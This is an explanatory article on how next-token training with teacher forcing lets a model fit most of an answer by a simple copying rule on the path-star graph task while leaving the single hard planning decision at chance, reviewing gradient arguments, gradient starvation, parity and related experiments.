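# Clever Hans shortcuts in next-token training: how an easy copying rule leaves a hard decision unlearned

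## Next-token training and the graph task used to study it

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Next-token training adjusts the network to give high probability to the actual next token at every position in many example sequences. Language models do most of their learning this way, and researchers also use it to train models of proteins.

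In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) described how next-token training can fail. A model can fit most of an answer with a trivial rule, reading each token off the correct token just before it, and never learn the single early decision that the rest of the answer depends on. At test time, it makes that decision no better than chance. They called the rule the Clever Hans cheat and built a small graph puzzle, the path-star task, to isolate it. Researchers have since debated what causes the failure and how far it extends beyond the puzzle.

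### The training objective

Take the prompt "Capital of Peru?" and the answer "Lima", with one letter per token. Write x for the prompt and r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the tokens of the answer. Training looks for network parameters θ that make this sum as large as possible, on average over the training examples:

log Pθ(r₁ | x) + log Pθ(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log Pθ(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The probability of the complete answer is the product of these probabilities, so the sum of their logarithms is the answer's log-probability.

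In practice the software puts a minus sign in front and minimises the result, which is called the cross-entropy loss. In general, cross-entropy compares a target distribution with a model's distribution by multiplying the log of the model's probability for each possible token by the target's probability, adding up the products and flipping the sign. Here the target puts all its probability on the one correct token, so the loss is minus the log of the model's probability for that token. Suppose the model gives L a probability of 0.5, i 0.9, m 0.8 and a 0.95. With natural logarithms the four losses are 0.69, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05. They total 1.07, and well over half of that comes from the first letter. A token with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01 and has almost no further effect on the parameters.

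When the model predicts the "m" during training, its input is the prompt plus the correct letters "Li", whatever the model would have written by itself. Suppose it gives the highest probability to C, for Cusco, as the first letter. The loss on the first letter penalises that, but the model still predicts the second letter from the prompt plus "L". Training a model to continue from the correct answer so far, instead of from its own output, is called teacher forcing.

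After training, there is no correct answer to feed in. The model outputs a letter, the software appends it to the input, and the model predicts the next one. This is free generation, technically called autoregressive inference. If the first letter is C, a model that spells well will go on to write "Cusco" without another mistake.

People use "next-token prediction" for both procedures. Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper depends on distinguishing them, because a model can fail at each for different reasons.

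### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted a task in which one token, at a known position, requires planning, because such tokens are hard to pinpoint in a novel or a proof. A path-star graph G(d, l) has a start node with d arms that never branch or rejoin. Each arm has l nodes, counting the start, so the graph has d(l − 1) + 1 nodes. (In one passage they count l edges per arm, but in the experiments they count nodes.) The model receives the graph, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write out the arm from start to goal.

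Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small instance with three arms of four nodes:

```
4 → 8 → 2  → 7
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The start is 4 and the goal is 7, so the right answer is 4 8 2 7. The model gets no picture, only a line of text such as this:

```
4 9 | 2 7 | 5 10 | 4 8 | 1 3 | 10 6 | 8 2 | 4 5 | 9 1 / 4 7 = 4 8 2 7
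```

Each pair of numbers is an edge, with the node nearer the start written first. The start and the goal follow the slash, and the answer follows the equals sign. The loss covers only the answer. As Frydenlund points out, the graph is random, so the model would learn nothing from predicting it.

The format rules out some easy solutions. The edges are listed in random order; if each arm appeared as one block, a model could find the correct first node by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal. The node numbers are arbitrary and change between examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew them from a pool of 100, which allows more than 10¹⁹ ways to label even this ten-node graph. With only 200,000 training examples, a model can't succeed by memorising graphs. They also kept d and l the same in training and testing, so an unfamiliar graph size can't explain a model's failure.

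A later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), puts the start and goal before the edge list instead of after it. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each token cannot use later tokens. When the goal comes at the end, the network therefore has to process every edge before it has any information about which node to look for.

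One way to solve the puzzle is to search forwards from node 4, which has edges to 8, 9 and 5. Following each arm to its end leads to 7, 3 and 6, and the solution is the arm that ends at 7. This takes nine edge look-ups here and d(l − 1) in general.

Walking back from the goal is less work. Only one edge has 7 in second place, and it comes from 2. The only edge into 2 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from the start. This takes three look-ups, or l − 1 in general, and none of them involves a choice. Reversing the resulting list of nodes gives the path from start to goal.

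By either route, nearly all of the work has to happen before the 8 comes out. The 8 is the hard token, the one place in the answer where the model must choose among the arms. A random pick is right with probability 1/d, here one time in three, and this is the chance level for the whole task. Once the 8 is in place, 2 and 7 are easy tokens, since each is the only node that follows the one before it. The opening 4 just repeats the prompt. (Bachmann and Nagarajan's name for the hard token is the "indecipherable token"; Frydenlund's is the "leading node".)

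The puzzle is meant for studying next-token training, not for testing chatbots. In an *FAQ* about the paper, one of its authors replies to readers whose favourite language model solved the puzzle easily. The author asks whether a model would learn a skill that current models lack if developers collected many demonstrations of that skill and trained the model on them token by token.

### What the chain rule does and does not guarantee

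Elementary probability seems to offer a complete defence of next-token prediction. By the chain rule, any distribution over sequences is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

If a predictor's every factor equals the true one, sampling from it token by token produces sequences with exactly the right distribution, however much planning went into the original sequences. For the graph above, that predictor gives 8 a probability of 1 after the opening 4 and gives 9 and 5 a probability of 0, so it solves the puzzle while predicting one token at a time.

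Those factors exist, but a model still has to compute them. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the exact probability of the next token is a sum over everything that could come after it. This sum is intractable in general, so an autoregressive model replaces it with a learned network. In the puzzle, the probability that the answer begins with 8 is the total probability of all complete answers that begin with 8. The first factor therefore depends on the rest of the path, which the network has to work out internally before it writes anything.

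How hard a single factor is to compute depends on the order in which the sequence is written. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to factorise a sequence. If the example answer is written backwards, as 7 2 8 4, each factor after the goal needs only one edge look-up. This removes the hard decision without changing the probability of any path.

Frydenlund's 2024 paper shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out the left-to-right computation. It uses programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so a valid program proves that some transformer can do the same computation. One of the programs solves the puzzle within the limits of a decoder-only transformer. This program is complicated because information can only flow forwards through the text, which means it needs different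 rules for connecting earlier edges and later ones. Frydenlund adds that training may not find the solution even if a transformer can represent it.

The next-token loss is lowest for a model that solves the puzzle. Such a model has zero loss on the hard token, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over d first nodes has a loss of log d, about 1.10 for three arms. But gradient descent only makes small changes to the parameters, each of which tends to lower the loss a little, and the chain rule does not guarantee that these changes will lead from a random starting point to a network that traces the path.

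### Compounding errors are a separate problem

The more familiar objection to next-token predictors, made by Yann LeCun among others, is that when a model generates text freely, the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the answer. If the model gets each token wrong with probability ε, provided that all the tokens before it are right, the chance of a perfect L-token answer is (1 − ε)ᴸ. With an error rate of 0.01, the chance of a perfect 200-token answer is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In a harsher version of the objection, one mistake also makes others more likely, because teacher forcing trained the model only to continue from correct beginnings.

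Both versions assume that training produced a good next-token predictor and that the problem starts when the model runs on its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan claim that training may not produce a good predictor at all. They distinguish the two cases with two hypothetical models, one that picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly, and another that has learned to find the right arm but can make an occasional small error at any step.

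On a graph with three arms, a model that picks an arm at random is right a third of the time, whether the arms have 4 nodes or 40. If it is given the correct first node, it is always right. A model with a 1% error rate per node gets 97% of the four-node arms right and 68% of the forty-node arms, and giving it the first node hardly helps. Accuracy that falls as the arms get longer therefore suggests compounding errors, while accuracy near 1/d at every length suggests that the model hasn't learned to choose the right arm.

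The remedies differ too. A model that slips occasionally has the right next step available nearly every time, so an external program can correct it by checking the output, backing up and trying again. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program can correct a model that never learned the choice. That is slightly too strong for this puzzle, since the program could have the model write out one arm after another until one ended at the goal. But the program would then be doing the search, and the model's probabilities would not help choose the arm.

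### The horse

Clever Hans was a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof to answer questions in arithmetic, reading and music. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. In *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911, Pfungst reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when the questioner did not. To test addition, the horse's owner whispered one number in its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 when the men repeated the same sums knowing the answers.

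The horse answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner, but 6% when large blinders blocked its view. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unintentionally gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. The horse stopped tapping when it saw this movement.

Machine-learning researchers also use the name "Clever Hans" more loosely, for models that rely on accidental correlations in their data, such as an image classifier that relies on a caption in the photograph. These shortcuts link the question to the answer and typically fail when the data change. Bachmann and Nagarajan use the name for a cue that comes from teacher forcing itself, which gives the model the correct answer so far. More training examples do not remove this cue, because each one includes its own answer. The failure appears even on new puzzles of the same kind as the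 training ones.

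## How the copying rule absorbs the training signal

Bachmann and Nagarajan use the term "Clever Hans cheat" for any simple rule that gets an answer token from the answer tokens already revealed, whereas the intended solution would get it from the prompt. On path-star graphs, the cheat is to find the edge that starts at the node just revealed and copy the node at its other end.

They explain the failure in two stages. The model first learns the copying rule, which fits nearly all of the answer. After that, only the hard token's label can still train it to search the graph, and that one label is not enough. They support this with experiments and informal reasoning and say they have no formal proof, so some of the steps below rest on measurements and others only on argument.

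### The loss on each token

The ten-node graph from earlier has start 4, goal 7 and answer 4 8 2 7. The vocabulary consists of 100 node numbers and three punctuation marks. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over these 103 tokens, so each answer token has a loss of about log 103, or 4.63, and the whole answer has a loss of 18.5.

The model barely needs the graph to predict the opening 4 and the final 7. As Frydenlund points out, the start and the goal have fixed places in the prompt and in the answer, so the model can copy them by position. To predict the 2, it needs the edge "8 2". The edge list also contains "4 8", so the rule has to pick the 8 that comes first in its pair. That is still easy for a transformer. Bachmann and Nagarajan compare the rule to an induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after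 it.

At the start node, the same look-up returns all three neighbours, so the rule can at best give each a probability of one third. Frydenlund found that models that fail the task end up with a uniform distribution over the start node's neighbours.

| Token | Easiest way to predict it | Loss before training | Loss with the easy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | copy the start from the prompt | 4.63 | 0 |
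| 8 | guess among the neighbours of 4 | 4.63 | 1.10 |
| 2 | follow the edge from 8 | 4.63 | 0 |
| 7 | copy the goal, or follow the edge from 2 | 4.63 | 0 |

The easy rules remove 94% of the initial loss, and the model still has no idea which arm leads to 7.

That the easy tokens come first in training is a hypothesis. Bachmann and Nagarajan infer it from the simplicity of the look-up. What they measured is the end state, in which trained models follow an arm almost perfectly but choose it at random. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give the same order of events and cite earlier findings that networks learn simple predictive features first. (Nagarajan is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent endorsement.)

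### The gradient at the output

The loss only changes the model through its gradient, and the gradient at the output has a simple form. The network gives each token k in the vocabulary a score zₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If c is the correct token, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zₖ is pₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. So

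∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where y is the one-hot target, a vector with a 1 for the correct token and a 0 everywhere else. Gradient descent moves the scores in the opposite direction, which raises the score of the correct token and lowers the rest.

Suppose the copying rule gives the 2 a probability of 0.999. The gradient is −0.001 for the 2, with +0.001 shared among the other 102 tokens. As the rule improves, the gradient goes to zero, and the token stops affecting the parameters.

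The hard token behaves differently. Its gradient stays large in every single example, but it points in a different direction depending on the goal. Here it is for the same graph with each of the three possible goals, when the model gives each neighbour of the start a probability of one third:

| Goal | Correct first node | Gradient for 8 | Gradient for 9 | Gradient for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
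| 3 | 9 | +1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| 6 | 5 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |

Each column adds up to zero, and the three cases are equally likely because the goal is at the end of a randomly chosen arm. The average gradient at the output is therefore zero.

By the chain rule, the parameter gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters. If the model's computation at this position ignored the goal, J would be the same in all three cases. The average gradient would then be Jᵀ times zero, so the parameters would not change.

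A real model has the goal in its input, so J does vary a little, but this helps only if the variation correlates with which arm is correct. Suppose one hidden unit is active whenever the goal is 7. In this graph, 8 is the correct choice when that unit is active. In other graphs, 7 is at the end of an arm that starts with some other number, so the updates to the unit's outgoing connections cancel out over many examples. A unit that responded more strongly to nodes on the goal's arm than to other nodes would get a consistent update, and training would strengthen it. But a model with such a unit would already be doing part of the search. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a walk with even one wrong step ends at an unrelated node, which would leave gradient descent with little partial progress to reinforce.

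The hard token is starved of gradient only in the sense that its gradient has no component that points the same way from one example to the next. By the time the copying rule fits, that gradient is by far the largest in the answer.

The cancellation applies to an average over fresh graphs. In a fixed training set, each graph appears with only one goal, so the leftovers don't cancel and the model can fit them by memorising. Most of Bachmann and Nagarajan's models reached perfect accuracy on their 200,000 training examples, including the hard tokens, but still guessed on new graphs. The loss on the hard token should therefore plateau at log d when training keeps generating new graphs, but on a repeated training set it can fall to zero without the model learning to choose.

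### What the later tokens could have taught

The later nodes are also the steps of the walk back from the goal. Without the revealed nodes, the model would need one look-up from the goal to predict the 2 and two to predict the 8. On a longer arm, each node would take one more look-up than the last, from the node next to the goal back to the hard token.

Copying uses the same edges in the opposite direction. To get from 8 to 2, the model finds the edge with 8 in first place and copies the number after it, whereas getting from 2 back to 8 requires finding the edge with 2 in second place and copying the number before it. A model can perform the forward look-up on millions of training examples without ever performing the backward one.

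There is direct evidence that a model can use the later tokens as steps toward learning the hard one. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the answer tokens that are normally revealed during training, a version of GPT-2 learned the nodes near the goal first and the hard token last. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw the same order in their run. This shows that the labels for the later tokens contain usable information about the backward walk, at least for some models and small graphs. The copying rule lets a model fit those labels without using that information.

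Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. In their example, Bob turns on his friend Alex, loses the fight and confesses that he is a double agent who had orders to attack. He then turns out to have lost on purpose and to have secrets to pass on. An author has to plan this resolution before writing the attack. In training, however, a model is given the attack and the confession before it predicts the resolution, so it can fit the resolution by simple deduction. The resolution then no longer helps it learn how to set up the attack, and the model learns to produce arbitrary twists. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture.

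### How later losses can reach earlier positions

In a transformer, a token's loss can affect more than the prediction of that token. Attention lets the computation at one position use results from earlier positions, and during training the gradient flows back along the same connections.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, work out this effect by pretending that each position has its own copy of the parameters. The full gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions, in which the computation at position i affects the loss at position j, with i no later than j. Combined with the output gradient above, their formula becomes

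∇L = Σⱼ Σᵢ≤ⱼ Jᵢⱼᵀ (pⱼ − yⱼ)

where Jᵢⱼ describes how the parameters used at position i affect the scores at position j. The terms with i smaller than j can train the model to compute things before it needs them, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues built a task that depends on computing values before they are needed. At each step, the model reads a random number x. Its target is usually x, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer learned to compute sin(10x) for each number as it came in and add up the stored values later. When the researchers blocked the gradient from later losses to earlier positions, training mostly failed. With the sum as the target a tenth of the time, the error was 0.97 instead of 0.016. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

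On the path-star task, the model predicts the 8 at the position where it reads the opening 4 of the answer. At the next position, it reads the 8 and predicts the 2. Suppose that at the 4 it had found that 2 comes just before 7. This would not be enough to predict the 8, but attention could pass the result to the next position, where it would help predict the 2. The loss on the 2 would then reinforce this piece of the backward walk at the 4, where the model needs it to predict the 8.

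The copying rule prevents this without blocking any connection. It already gives the 2 a probability close to 1, so pⱼ − yⱼ is close to zero. That factor multiplies every term for the token, whatever the position of the computation. In Wu and colleagues' task, the model had no such shortcut, because the earlier numbers were random and no revealed token indicated the sum.

Later tokens can also influence the hard token in a simpler way, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training gradient for each position into three parts, one of which covers this influence. The "direct" part comes from the loss on the next token and passes through that position's internal state. The "pre-cached" part passes through the same state but comes from the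 losses on later tokens. The "shared" part bypasses that state and affects it only through the shared parameters.

If the model had learned the backward look-up at the easy positions, it could have used it at the hard one too. With the copying rule, the model learns only the forward look-up at the easy positions, and that look-up gives an even guess among the branches at the start node.

Both routes matter in practice. Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers to predict Othello moves and checked how well they represented each square of the board, including squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. The pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient contributed measurably to the representation of those squares, but the direct part did not. In tiny language models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29. So next-token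 training can teach a model things that it only needs later. However, neither group measured these gradients on path-star graphs, so the claim that the copying rule shuts them off there is an inference from the formula.

The inference also does not cover early training, when the copying rule does not yet fit. The easy tokens then have a substantial gradient, and some of it reaches the earlier positions. If a model learned the rule slowly enough, it might have time to learn the backward walk. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered this possibility when they found that models succeed on a path-star graph memorised in their parameters rather than given in the prompt. They rejected it for that setting because the models did not learn the nodes in reverse order and could learn the hard token even when it was the only answer token with a loss. Whether slower copying would help when the graph is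 in the prompt remains open.

### A gradient that points the wrong way

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, place the trouble earlier, at the very beginning of training. They analyse a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest interesting graph, with two arms of three nodes each. One of their prompts is

```
3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3
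```

The first eight numbers are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3, so the answer is 3 6 0. To solve this, the network's first layer can attend from the final token to the goal just before it. Its second layer can then find the goal in the edge list and retrieve the 6 in front of it.

Before training, the second layer attends equally to all ten tokens. Its output is therefore an average over everything the first layer has gathered, and the loss falls fastest when the first layer gathers more from places where the answer might be. The token just before the last is always the goal and never the answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, gradient descent on the next-token loss shifts the first layer's attention away from the preceding token, where the solution requires it, and toward tokens further back.

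The proof needs no copying rule, so it offers an alternative to the idea that the model fails to learn the hard token only because copying has absorbed the training signal from the other labels. It also contradicts Bachmann and Nagarajan's expectation that arms of three nodes would be easy because the first node is then directly before the goal. But the theorem covers a heavily restricted network, with some weights fixed at zero and the second layer still untrained. It also fits well with the rest of the account. A gradient that spreads attention over possible answers pushes the model towards a guess, and once the model guesses evenly among the arms, the average gradient at the output vanishes.

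### Gradient starvation in classifiers

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when a classifier learns from two features, one present in every example of a class and the other in only some. The more common feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to features that differ in strength. In its simplest demonstration, a network separates two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlap slightly from left to right, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. After a small shift opens a narrow gap between the classes, the network uses only the horizontal position. Every point on the correct side of the gap soon has a loss near zero, so almost no gradient is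 left for learning to use the vertical position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change the result.

Under their formal definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if training with a stronger feature 1 produces a network that responds less to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a two-class problem, when the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly in its parameters.

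Something similar happens with a single easy token in the path-star task. The model can predict the 2 forwards from the 8 or backwards from the 7. The forward way is easier, and once the model learns it, no loss remains on that token, so the backward way gets no gradient. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite Pezeshki and colleagues for this step.

The path-star task differs from a classifier in where the damage occurs. In a classifier, the strong feature lowers the loss on the same examples that the weak feature would have helped with, and the network gets those examples right. On the path-star task, the copying rule lowers the loss on the easy tokens but leaves it at log d on the hard token. The backward walk would have worked for all of them, but the network does not learn it from the easy tokens because copying already predicts those, and so cannot use it on the hard token, where copying fails.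 The theorem does not cover this situation, since it concerns a single label that either feature can predict. It supports the general idea that an easy feature can crowd out a harder one, but does not prove that this happens to the backward walk.

### Why more data does not help

An ordinary shortcut works with or without teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of multiplication, where a model can guess the leading digits of the product from the leading digits of the two numbers. The usual sign of such a shortcut is that the model fails on numbers longer than those in its training data.

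Given any node of an arm except the last, the copying rule finds the next one on every path-star graph, including graphs much larger than those in training. A model that had solved the whole puzzle might well use it too. The rule fails to help only at the start, which has several neighbours. Every puzzle includes that step, so the failure shows up on ordinary test examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the same failure in Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention, so it is not specific to transformers.

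A larger and more varied dataset can include examples that break an accidental correlation, but the copying rule holds in every path-star example. More data only makes the average gradient more exact. The easy tokens still contribute almost nothing to it, and the hard token's contributions cancel more completely. Unlimited data would prevent memorisation, but it would not make the backward walk any more useful for predicting the easy tokens.

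Experiments support this. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million examples in all, and models still failed on graphs with only nine nodes. Huang and colleagues used graphs with two arms of five nodes and varied the dataset size, and the accuracy of next-token training stayed at 50% at every size.

Bachmann and Nagarajan note that, for very small graphs, a lot of data could in principle also help by letting a model memorise every possible order of the edge list, along with the position of the correct first node in each. Two arms of five nodes have eight edges, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so their 200,000 examples cover almost all the orders, about five times each on average. Their models still chose between the two arms at random.

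### Too much supervision

Frydenlund describes the same mechanism as too much supervision. The term usually refers to the labels, but Frydenlund also counts the inputs, because in next-token training the labels are just part of the text, and the task designer also decides what the model sees when it predicts them. On this view, the path-star task supervises the model through the answer tokens it must predict, the correct answer tokens it receives as input, and the prompt, which lists every edge.

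These are harmful only in combination. When the model has to predict the 2, the revealed answer supplies the 8 and the prompt supplies the edge "8 2", so the label is trivial to predict. If the prompt lacked that edge, the copying rule would have nothing to look up. Frydenlund calls the result "adulterated" supervision. The labels should all have supported one task, but now only the hard token's label supports the search, and the rest support looking up an edge.

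Counting is another of Frydenlund's examples. A model trained on the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on to teach it to count can predict each number by remembering which number usually follows the previous one, without counting anything.

The two accounts agree on where the training signal goes but differ on what causes the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute it to a weakness of next-token training and expect the same weakness to appear in other tasks that require planning. Frydenlund attributes it to a badly constructed task, and reports that models can learn the task even with the copying rule available if training also includes easier parts of the search. On that evidence, the rule cannot be the whole cause. Frydenlund writes in a footnote that "shortcuts are probably the symptom, not the illness," but leaves open whether a learned shortcut does any harm of its own.

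## Why the hard decision is difficult to learn from its own label

Once the copying rule fits, a model can learn to search the graph only from the hard token's label. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this label is hard to learn from, because a model's predictions don't improve until it gets the whole search right. This is so even though the label is correct in every training example and the only general way to predict it is to find the right arm. Their argument has exceptions, and Nagarajan and other colleagues found the most striking one two years later.

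### An all-or-nothing search

The walk back from the goal can be treated as a short program. Each step takes one node and outputs another, and training has to find the right operation for every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate this with a set of candidate operations. Each candidate finds the current node in the edge list and outputs the token a fixed number of places before it, and the candidates differ only in that number.

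The edge list of the ten-node graph begins like this:

```
4 9 | 2 7 | 5 10 | ...
```

Going back one place from the goal, 7, gives 2, which is correct. Going back three places gives 9, but only because the shuffle put the edge "4 9" before "2 7". The walk is then on the wrong arm, even if every later step is correct. The same mistake would lead somewhere else in another graph, so the program's final output is no better than a random guess even though only one of its steps is wrong.

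A walk that gets only as far back as 2 doesn't improve the model's loss either, because it gives no basis for predicting 8 over 9 or 5.

Bachmann and Nagarajan put the general claim into their Proposition 3. Let C be a set of candidate subroutines with discrete outputs, and assume two things about the task:

- It requires composing l subroutines from C.
- The first k tokens of the answer are sensitive, meaning that a change to even one subroutine completely changes each of these tokens.

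Then learning the task from the labels of those k tokens alone takes at least some constant times |C|ˡ time, written Ω(|C|ˡ). On the path-star task, k is 1.

With 10 candidates for each of 5 steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible programs, and only one predicts the hard token. A sixth step would raise the total to a million. If every step had its own label, a learner could try the ten candidates for the first step, keep the one that works and move on to the next, finding the whole program in at most 50 trials. The later nodes of the arm could have served as those labels, but the copying rule made them trivial to predict.

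The proposition has no formal proof, and the count applies to a learner that tries complete programs one at a time. Gradient descent adjusts all the steps together, and a half-trained network can blend several candidates by spreading its attention over several places. This weakens the argument, but the right program still gets little weight. If each of five steps puts a tenth of its weight on the right candidate, the whole program gets 0.1⁵ of the weight, or 0.00001. This gives a faint signal that has to be detected against the noise from everything else in the blend.

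### Training on the hard token alone

If this is right, the hard token should be difficult to learn even when there is nothing to copy. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by cutting the answer down to that one token. They trained GPT-2 Large, a pretrained 36-layer model, with the same settings and number of examples as before.

| Graph | Chance level (%) | Accuracy on the hard token (%) |
|---|---|---|
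| G(2, 5) | 50 | 50.2 |
| G(2, 20) | 50 | 50.4 |
| G(5, 5) | 20 | 18.9 |
| G(10, 5) | 10 | 10.4 |
| G(20, 5) | 5 | 4.5 |

The model guessed on every graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues later saw the same failure in smaller transformers that they trained from scratch.

The experiment was designed to distinguish two explanations. The hard token might be easy to learn by itself, but the copying rule leaves the network in a state from which it can't learn the solution. Or the token might be hard anyway, and the copying rule only removes the help that later labels could have given. The result favours the second explanation, since the model still didn't learn the token when the rule was removed. This doesn't rule out further harm from the rule, because accuracy was already at chance and had no room to fall.

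It also gives a reason to doubt an obvious remedy, multiplying the hard token's loss by a large factor. As the factor grows, the other tokens matter less, and training approaches the experiment above. Also, after the copying rule fits, nearly all of the gradient comes from the hard token, so the factor just makes the whole gradient bigger. Bachmann and Nagarajan's optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which largely cancels the increase. They did not test intermediate factors, which might make a difference early on, while the easy tokens still have a substantial loss.

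An experiment by Frydenlund helps to locate the difficulty. Models had to write a scratchpad, or intermediate text before the answer, that paired the first node of every arm with the last node of the same arm, in numerical order. For the ten-node graph, one version would be "5 6, 8 7, 9 3". Models learned to pick out the first nodes, which are the neighbours of the start, and the last nodes, which appear in only one edge. They also learned to sort them. But they usually failed to match a first node with its last node, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

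That matching step requires no choice between arms, since 5 leads only to 6. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in reconstructing an arm, not in planning. This fits the all-or-nothing argument, which is about chaining look-ups and would apply equally to a graph with one possible route.

### The link to parity

Parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones, is the classic case in which partial work doesn't help predict the answer. If the bits are random and you have counted the ones in all but one of them, both answers are still equally likely. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so parity is as sensitive to its input as a function can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that transformers have long struggled with parity in experiments.

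Hu and colleagues connect parity to the path-star task in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024). The connection is easy to see with two arms. Give each level of the graph two nodes, a and b. For each bit, draw the edges to the next level straight across if the bit is 0 (a to a, b to b) and crossed if it is 1 (a to b, b to a). The bits 1, 0, 1 give this graph:

```
start → a1 → b2 → b3 → a4
start → b1 → a2 → a3 → b4
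```

Suppose the goal is a4. Each crossing swaps the arms, so the correct first node is a1 if the number of ones is even and b1 if it is odd. This example has two ones, so the answer is a1. A model that could predict the hard token on every two-arm graph could therefore compute parity. As Frydenlund points out, this means that predicting the hard token is at least as hard as computing parity.

Learning theory has several results about tasks like this. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), who showed that some multi-step tasks are computationally infeasible to learn from final answers alone but become learnable when the intermediate steps are written out before the answer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah published related negative results in 2017. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) makes the same comparison for a simplified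 transformer. With intermediate steps, the network learns to combine a few earlier values at a time until it reaches the answer, a process it can't learn from inputs and final answers alone.

In these positive results, the steps come before the answer, but in the path-star format they come after the hard token, so the model cannot use them to predict that token.

The negative results don't automatically transfer to the path-star task. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain that most of them show only that a learner must fail on at least one function in a class. For parity, the class usually contains one function for every subset of the bits, and the learner isn't told which subset counts. The path-star task has one fixed rule, and specially chosen starting parameters can make a single fixed function easy to learn. The best theoretical support so far for the difficulty of the hard token builds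 on more recent work by Abbe and colleagues and by Shoshani and Shamir, which shows that even the parity of all the bits, a single function, is hard to learn with gradient descent. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, a reduction extends this result to composing look-ups on a graph in the prompt.

Frydenlund had earlier suggested, more specifically, that the decision is hard to learn because the answer depends so heavily on one token, the goal. In the ten-node graph, changing the goal in the prompt from 7 to 3 changes the correct first node from 8 to 9, although everything else stays the same. This explanation, called the sensitivity conjecture, predicts that the task will be easier to learn if the prompt names several nodes of the correct arm, because the answer would then depend less on any one of them.

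Frydenlund tried this by training with a random selection of the arm's nodes in the query and testing with only the goal. Models learned the task on small graphs, but they learned it better when the query named just one node, drawn at random from the arm, which leaves the answer as sensitive to a single token as before. Frydenlund therefore attributes both successes to the easier sub-problems that arise when a named node happens to be close to the start. The conjecture could still be right, since naming several nodes may have added noise that hid a benefit, but there is little evidence for it.

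### Where the argument fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan list several situations in which a model could learn the hard token from its own label. The arm could be short, as with ten candidates and two steps, which give only 100 programs. The graph could be so small that the model can memorise its possible edge lists. Pretraining could also help. If a model has already seen path-finding with every step written out, it may be able to use the whole walk as a single subroutine. Pretraining on ordinary text evidently did not give GPT-2 anything like this.

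The remaining exception is more awkward because it includes the path-star task itself. Every step of the walk repeats the same operation, finding the node before the current one. A learner that assumed this from the start would have only ten programs to try, however long the arm. Transformers probably gain little from the repetition because each layer has its own parameters, so a look-up one layer learns isn't automatically available to the next.

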